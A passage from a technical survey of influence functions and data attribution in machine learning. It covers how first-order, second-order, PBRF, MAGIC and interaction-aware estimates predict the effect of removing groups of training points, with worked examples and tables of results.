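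With an additive estimate, finding the group of k points with the largest estimated effect only requires picking the k points with the largest scores, because swapping any of them for a lower-scoring point reduces the sum. That group may not have the largest actual effect.

A variation on example (b) shows how the ranking can go wrong. Give ten of the ninety low points the value y = 4 instead of 0, and call them the raised points. The fitted slope is now 130/180 = 0.722. Removing either the ten raised points or the ten high points lowers it:

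| Estimate | Ten raised points | Ten high points |
|---|---:|---:|
| First-order influence | −0.182 | −0.139 |
| Rescaled influence | −0.183 | −0.146 |
| Second-order influence | −0.192 | −0.223 |
| Actual effect | −0.193 | −0.278 |

Each raised point has a larger effect on its own than any high point, so both additive estimates wrongly rank the raised points as the more influential group. Removing the high points together has the larger effect because they supply half the curvature. Second-order influence ranks the two groups correctly but still underestimates the larger effect.

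Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They show that removing c copies of a point with leverage h has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one copy, which is always more than c times. They also describe cancellation, where removing either of two points raises the target, but removing both raises it less than removing one of them. They prove that either effect can make a ranking of single points fail in linear regression, even when the ranking uses each point's exact effect. A ranking by first-order influence can fail even when k = 1, because it ignores leverage.

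Since the second-order estimate includes interactions between points, it can't be maximised by ranking them. Basu, You and Feizi turned the search into a quadratic programme. Each training point gets a selection weight wᵢ, and the aim is to maximise

c₁ Σ wᵢaᵢ + c₂ Σ wᵢwⱼBᵢⱼ,

with at most k nonzero weights. Here aᵢ is the point's individual contribution, Bᵢⱼ is the interaction between two points, and c₁ and c₂ are the coefficients from the removal formula. The limit on nonzero weights makes the problem combinatorial, so they replaced it with a limit on the sum of the weights' absolute values and used projected gradient descent.

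They tried this on 20,000 synthetic points, with groups of 10 to 30 per cent of the data, and measured influence with the second-order estimate, the quantity they were maximising. By that measure, the selected groups had greater influence than random groups or groups chosen by first-order ranking. This shows that the optimisation improved its own objective, but not whether retraining without the selected groups would have had a larger effect.

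A simpler approach is to remove the most influential point, refit the model, rescore the remaining points and repeat. Hu and colleagues found that this stepwise method beat a single ranking at every group size they tried, on a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network. It can still fail when the most influential single point doesn't belong to the most influential group. In the variation on example (b), the stepwise method removes five raised points before switching to the high points, and the slope falls by 0.222, 80 per cent of the largest possible fall.

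In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) asked a more practical question, whether removing at most 1 per cent of the data can reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. In one synthetic dataset, 1,000 points followed a downward slope and ten points lay far to the right, which made the fitted slope 0.52. Removing those ten changed it to −0.99. The top-ranked points, whether by first-order influence or by exact single-point effect, were a mixture of the two kinds, and removing them left the slope positive.

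Both rankings also failed on real data. In a gene-expression dataset of 65,539 points, neither found a set whose removal reversed the sign of a coefficient, even with 656 points to remove. The stepwise method with exact single-point effects found 172 points whose removal changed the coefficient from 0.536 to −0.003. It also passed every other test in the study, and Huang and colleagues knew of failures only in data constructed to defeat it. These results don't contradict the theoretical failures, because a set can reverse a sign without being the most influential set of its size.

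The stepwise method is accurate but slow. On 75,000 simulated points with 50 features, first-order ranking took 0.03 seconds and the stepwise method took 75.54 seconds. That is practical for linear regression, but a model that takes hours to train would need retraining after each removal.

Konrad and Kuschnig found a fast and exact method for a single regression coefficient. The effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' gradients divided by the remaining curvature. Neither the sum nor the remaining curvature involves interactions between points, although their ratio does. The algorithm scores each point by its gradient contribution plus η times its curvature and selects the k points with the highest scores. It then sets η to the resulting ratio and repeats until the selection stops changing.

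In the variation on example (b), η starts at zero and the algorithm first selects the ten raised points, whose ratio is 0.193. With η = 0.193, a high point scores 2.5 + 9 × 0.193 = 4.24 and a raised point scores 3.28 + 0.193 = 3.47, so the high points replace the raised ones. The high points have a ratio of 0.278, and the algorithm selects them again in the next round. In regressions with several variables, the guarantee applies after adjusting the data for the other variables, and only if that adjustment stays fixed when points are removed.

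## From 2021: neural networks and later attribution methods

The estimates described so far assume that training ends at the single lowest point of the loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. In 2021, Basu, Pope and Feizi called influence estimates for deep networks "fragile". In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues examined why these estimates differ from the results of retraining.

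### What breaks in a neural network

A large network usually has many parameter settings that fit the training data equally well. The loss is then flat in some directions and may curve downward in others, so the Hessian can be singular or indefinite. Researchers usually replace it with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. This rules out downward curvature for common losses. They then add damping, a positive constant on the diagonal, to make the matrix invertible. *Steering by Influence* (October 2026) makes both changes.

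Training also tends to stop before it reaches a minimum. If training in example (b) had stopped at a slope of 0.4 instead of 0.5, training to convergence without one of the low points would raise the slope by 0.103, to 0.503. Finishing the training accounts for 0.100 of that rise, and removing the point accounts for only 0.003.

Finally, two training runs on the same data can produce different networks, because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of an estimate to show the consequence:

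expected squared error = (estimate − average retrained output)² + variance of the retrained output.

Retraining with different random seeds produces variance in the output that doesn't depend on the estimate, so no attribution method can reduce it. If a new seed changes the output more than removing the group does, comparing an estimate with one retrained network mostly measures noise.

### The proximal Bregman response function

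Bae and colleagues went from full retraining to the influence estimate in five steps, and measured how far the network's predictions moved at each one:

- Retraining starts from the trained network instead of from scratch.
- A penalty keeps the parameters close to their trained values, which is the effect of damping.
- A substitute loss, for which the trained parameters are already optimal, replaces the training loss.
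- A straight-line approximation replaces the solution of that problem.
- An iterative method solves the resulting linear system approximately.

The solution after the third step is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For a group, it is the set of parameters θ that minimises

(average divergence between new and old outputs on the training data) − (1/n) · (summed loss of the group) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖².

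The first term uses a Bregman divergence, which is the amount by which the loss at the new output exceeds a straight-line extrapolation of the loss from the old output. For squared loss, this is half the squared distance between the two outputs. The first term therefore penalises changes in the network's predictions, the second rewards a worse fit to the group, and the third penalises changes in the parameters, with λ as the damping.

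Retraining shows what the model would have been if it had been trained without the group, whereas the PBRF shows how the finished model would change if it were adjusted to fit the group less well while staying close to its present predictions and parameters.

In example (b), the two agree when there is no damping, since both take the slope from 0.5 to 0 when the high points are removed. With damping of 90 added to the Hessian of 180, the PBRF changes the slope by only −0.25, and first-order influence predicts a change of −0.17. Even a perfect estimate of the PBRF would then be half the actual effect.

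Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training points, one at a time, from models ranging from logistic regression to a small language model. In the neural networks, the first three steps accounted for most of the mismatch. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, they also measured the Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and changes in test loss. It was between −0.08 and 0.12 when they retrained from scratch, and between 0.52 and 0.99 for the PBRF. Each correlation is imprecise because it is based on only 20 removals, but in all five networks the estimates matched the PBRF better than they matched retraining.

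This evidence is weaker for groups than for single points. As Bae and colleagues removed more of one network's training data, the error from the linear approximation rose sharply, and so did the gap between retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained network.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the PBRF for much larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), an interpretability survey, presents the PBRF as a response to the poor performance of the original influence functions. The PBRF changes what the estimates are supposed to match, but it doesn't make them better at predicting the results of retraining. Bae and colleagues argue that it is good enough for finding mislabelled examples, but whether a model could do without one hospital's records still depends on how it would perform if retrained without them.

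### Random subsets as the standard test

*Datamodels* (2022) still used retraining as the standard, but fitted a predictor to the results. The method trains many networks on random subsets of the data, such as half of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For each test image, it then fits a linear function that predicts the network's output from which training points were in the subset. On new subsets, the predictions almost perfectly matched the true outputs, which were averaged over 100 networks per subset to reduce the noise from random seeds.

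A linear datamodel is additive, because its prediction for a subset is a sum of weights for the points in it. Influence estimates therefore fail on random subsets because of the scores themselves, not because the scores are added. Fitting a datamodel gives better scores, but it takes a very large number of training runs.

*TRAK* (2023) computes scores from compressed gradients averaged over far fewer networks. It measures the scores' accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute the LDS for one test point, researchers draw random training subsets of equal size and retrain on each. They add up the scores of the points in each subset and take the Spearman correlation between these sums and the retrained models' outputs. Papers usually report the average LDS over many test points.

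The LDS is harder in one respect than the 2019 tests because its subsets are all the same size, while the 2019 groups varied a hundredfold. But the LDS only measures whether the predicted effects are in the right order, not whether their magnitudes are right. Random subsets also seldom contain the concentrations of similar points that caused the largest errors in logistic regression.

In 2025 Ilyas and Engstrom raised the LDS close to its maximum for small removals. Their method, MAGIC, fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, so the output of training depends only on the weights of the training points. It then differentiates the output with respect to those weights through the whole training run, starting with the target's sensitivity to the final parameters. At each training step it reloads the saved state, records how each point's weight affected that update, and passes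 the sensitivity back to the previous step. The result is still a first-order influence, but it is the derivative of the actual training procedure and requires no Hessian.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1 per cent subsets of CIFAR-10 and retrained ResNet-9, a small image classifier. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC reached 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the actual values. Its LDS fell as the share of data removed rose to 20 per cent, because MAGIC still extrapolates linearly.

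For each test point, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so it suits a few important predictions better than thousands. It also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, and many standard training procedures don't meet this requirement. One workaround is to treat the network after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* continued work on this approach in September 2026.

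Other recent work tests selected groups instead of random ones. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a group by how much more uncertain a prediction would become without it, so near-duplicates don't each get full credit. The paper tests the scores by removing the top-ranked groups, by finding deliberately poisoned examples, and by choosing small training sets.

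### Scoring whole groups to save time

First-order influence normally requires a separate gradient for every training point. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) divides the data into groups in advance and computes one gradient for each group's summed loss. With n training points in k groups, this takes k batched gradient calculations instead of n separate ones, and it made several attribution methods up to 10 to 50 times faster.

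First-order influence is additive, so each group's estimate stays the same. The method saves time but doesn't correct underestimation, and dividing the data differently requires computing new gradients.

The choice of groups also matters. The highest-scoring random groups of 64 points contained about as many points with negative scores as positive ones. When Ley and colleagues clustered points by their gradients, the top group contained only points with positive scores. Groups can still be too large. In a search for mislabelled digits with TracIn, a related method that compares gradients during training, groups of 64 cut the running time from 208 to 8 seconds with no loss of accuracy. Groups of 256 took 6 seconds but did little better than chance.

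### Interactions through the target

The interaction-aware influence of Heo and colleagues keeps the first-order change in the parameters but allows for curvature in the target. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ be the predicted parameter change from removing point i, where gᵢ is that point's gradient, and let u be the sum over the group. The estimate is

∇f(θ̂)ᵀu + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀ∇²f(θ̂)uⱼ.

The double sum covers every pair of members, including each member paired with itself. A pair contributes a positive amount if its members move the parameters in similar directions, as measured by the curvature of the target. In binary logistic regression, with p as the predicted probability and y as the label, the contribution of points a and b is

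(pₐ − yₐ)(p_b − y_b) · xₐᵀMx_b, where M = H⁻¹∇²f(θ̂)H⁻¹.

Two points with similar features therefore have a positive interaction if their labels match and a negative one if their labels differ. When the target is a loss, removing two similar points with the same label raises the loss more, or lowers it less, than the sum of their separate scores would indicate.

Heo and colleagues argue that additive estimates are too small for groups of similar points because they leave out these interactions. This can be only part of the explanation, because the 2019 study also found underestimation for linear predictions, where ∇²f and therefore every interaction is zero. In example (b), interaction-aware influence still predicts a change of −0.25 in the slope instead of −0.5, because its Hessian still includes the group's curvature.

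A complete second-order expansion needs both the curvature of the target and the second-order change in the parameters, which Basu, You and Feizi estimated in 2020. For the earlier test point with x = 1 and y = 1, first-order influence predicted a rise in loss of 0.125, but the actual rise was 0.375. The target's curvature adds 0.031 to the prediction, and the second-order change in the parameters, the larger correction here, adds 0.063 if the other points keep their weights. This brings the prediction to 0.219, still well below the actual rise.

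Heo and colleagues tested the estimates on six pairs of datasets and models: logistic regression on handwritten digits; small networks on digits, clothing images and two regression datasets; and ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. They used coherent groups, each made up of a random training point and the points for which the model gave the most similar outputs, usually 400 in all. For each pair, they removed 50 groups one at a time, retrained the model from scratch, and measured the change in average test loss.

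The Spearman correlation for first-order influence ranged from strong on the digits to near zero on the harder pairs. Interaction-aware influence had the highest correlation on all six, with a gain of up to 0.67. For these models, completing the expansion by adding the unstable 2020 correction to interaction-aware influence either made almost no difference or lowered the correlation substantially. The study doesn't report raw R², so it is unclear whether the estimates were the right size.

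The choice of average test loss may partly explain the large gain. At a minimum of the average training loss, the gradient of that loss is zero. The gradient of the average test loss may then also be small, so first-order influence provides little information. Example (b) shows the extreme case, where the target is the average loss on the original 100 points. First-order influence predicts no change for any group, but removing the high points raises the loss by 0.225 and removing ten low points raises it by 0.0008. Interaction-aware influence predicts increases of 0.056 and 0.0007, which ranks the two groups correctly but gives only a quarter of the larger effect.

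Heo and colleagues also used the interactions to choose fine-tuning data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. From about 270,000 instruction examples, they selected 5 per cent for each of seven tasks. The procedure adds one example at a time and penalises candidates whose effects overlap with those already chosen. Fine-tuning on the selected examples gave an average score of 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for selecting the examples with the highest first-order scores. Interaction-aware selection scored highest on five of the seven tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 52.7, while two methods based on text similarity scored about 58.

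The first-order method used the same gradients and differed only in ignoring interactions, so the comparison is good evidence that accounting for interactions helps with selection. In a smaller test on digits, first-order selection picked examples from only a few classes. But a good selection needs variety, and an estimator can provide variety without accurately predicting the effect of removing a group.

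### Members with different effects

A first-order estimate near zero can mean that every member of a group has little influence, or that large influences cancel out. Choi and colleagues cluster a group's members by gradient similarity. With two clusters, the estimated parameter changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ add up to the original first-order estimate. The method replaces this sum with α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂, choosing the weights that minimise a quadratic that leaves out the group's curvature. This amounts to a Newton step restricted to combinations of Δ₁ and Δ₂.

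First-order influence had the wrong sign in the earlier example, where the axes contributed 3 and −2. A single positive weight can't reverse that sign, but using two weights can help. If each cluster lay along a different axis, weights of 1.33 and 2.5 would give the Newton estimate, 4 − 5 = −1.

Choi and colleagues removed 100 random groups from each of three models and predicted the change in loss on each of 100 test points. They compared the predictions with the PBRF and not with retraining. The table gives medians over the test points:

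| Model and share removed | First-order Spearman | First-order R² | One weight, R² | Two weights, R² | Unrestricted step, R² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish, 30% | 0.984 | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.945 | 0.990 |
| Small network, digits, 10% | 0.997 | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.975 | Not reported |

For the two networks, most of the improvement came from rescaling the whole estimate with one weight. Splitting the group mattered more for logistic regression. As groups grew, first-order estimates lost accuracy faster on the size of the effects than on their ranking. On the digits, raw R² fell from 0.990 to 0.921 as removals rose from 1 to 30 per cent, while the Spearman correlation only fell from 0.999 to 0.992.

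The clusters could be very uneven in size. One group of 6,000 digits split into clusters of 5,997 and 3 images, which had opposite effects on several classes. Across all 100 groups of digits, the clusters' effects were more often unrelated than opposed. Leaving out the smaller cluster's contribution still reduced the median R² from 0.995 to 0.636.

### Why the two 2026 studies differ

First-order influence ranked groups almost perfectly in the study by Choi and colleagues, but its correlation was near zero on the harder cases that Heo and colleagues tested. Group size is unlikely to explain the difference, since on CIFAR-10 Choi and colleagues removed 500 images at a time and Heo and colleagues removed 400.

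Much of the difference probably comes from what the estimates were compared with. Ilyas and Engstrom also removed random groups of 1 per cent from CIFAR-10, trained a ResNet-9 and predicted losses on single test points, but they compared the predictions with the results of retraining. Existing methods had a correlation of only 0.25 with those results, whereas first-order influence had a correlation of 0.986 with the PBRF. Stronger damping probably helped too. Choi and colleagues used 0.1 for the digits and 0.3 for CIFAR-10, in both the estimate and the PBRF, while Heo and colleagues used 0.01. Bae and colleagues had found that stronger damping reduces the error of the straight-line approximation because it keeps the PBRF close to the trained parameters.

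Noise from retraining can't be the whole explanation, because interaction-aware influence did much better than first-order influence against the same retrained models. First-order influence must have missed a predictable effect in those models. One likely source is the coherent groups, whose similar members push the parameters in the same direction, so their interactions add up, whereas many of these interactions cancel in a random group. Another is the target, because the loss on a single test point usually has a larger gradient than the average test loss that Heo and colleagues predicted. Neither study tested coherent groups against the PBRF or random groups against retraining, so it remains unknown how much of the difference comes from the groups and how much from the reference.
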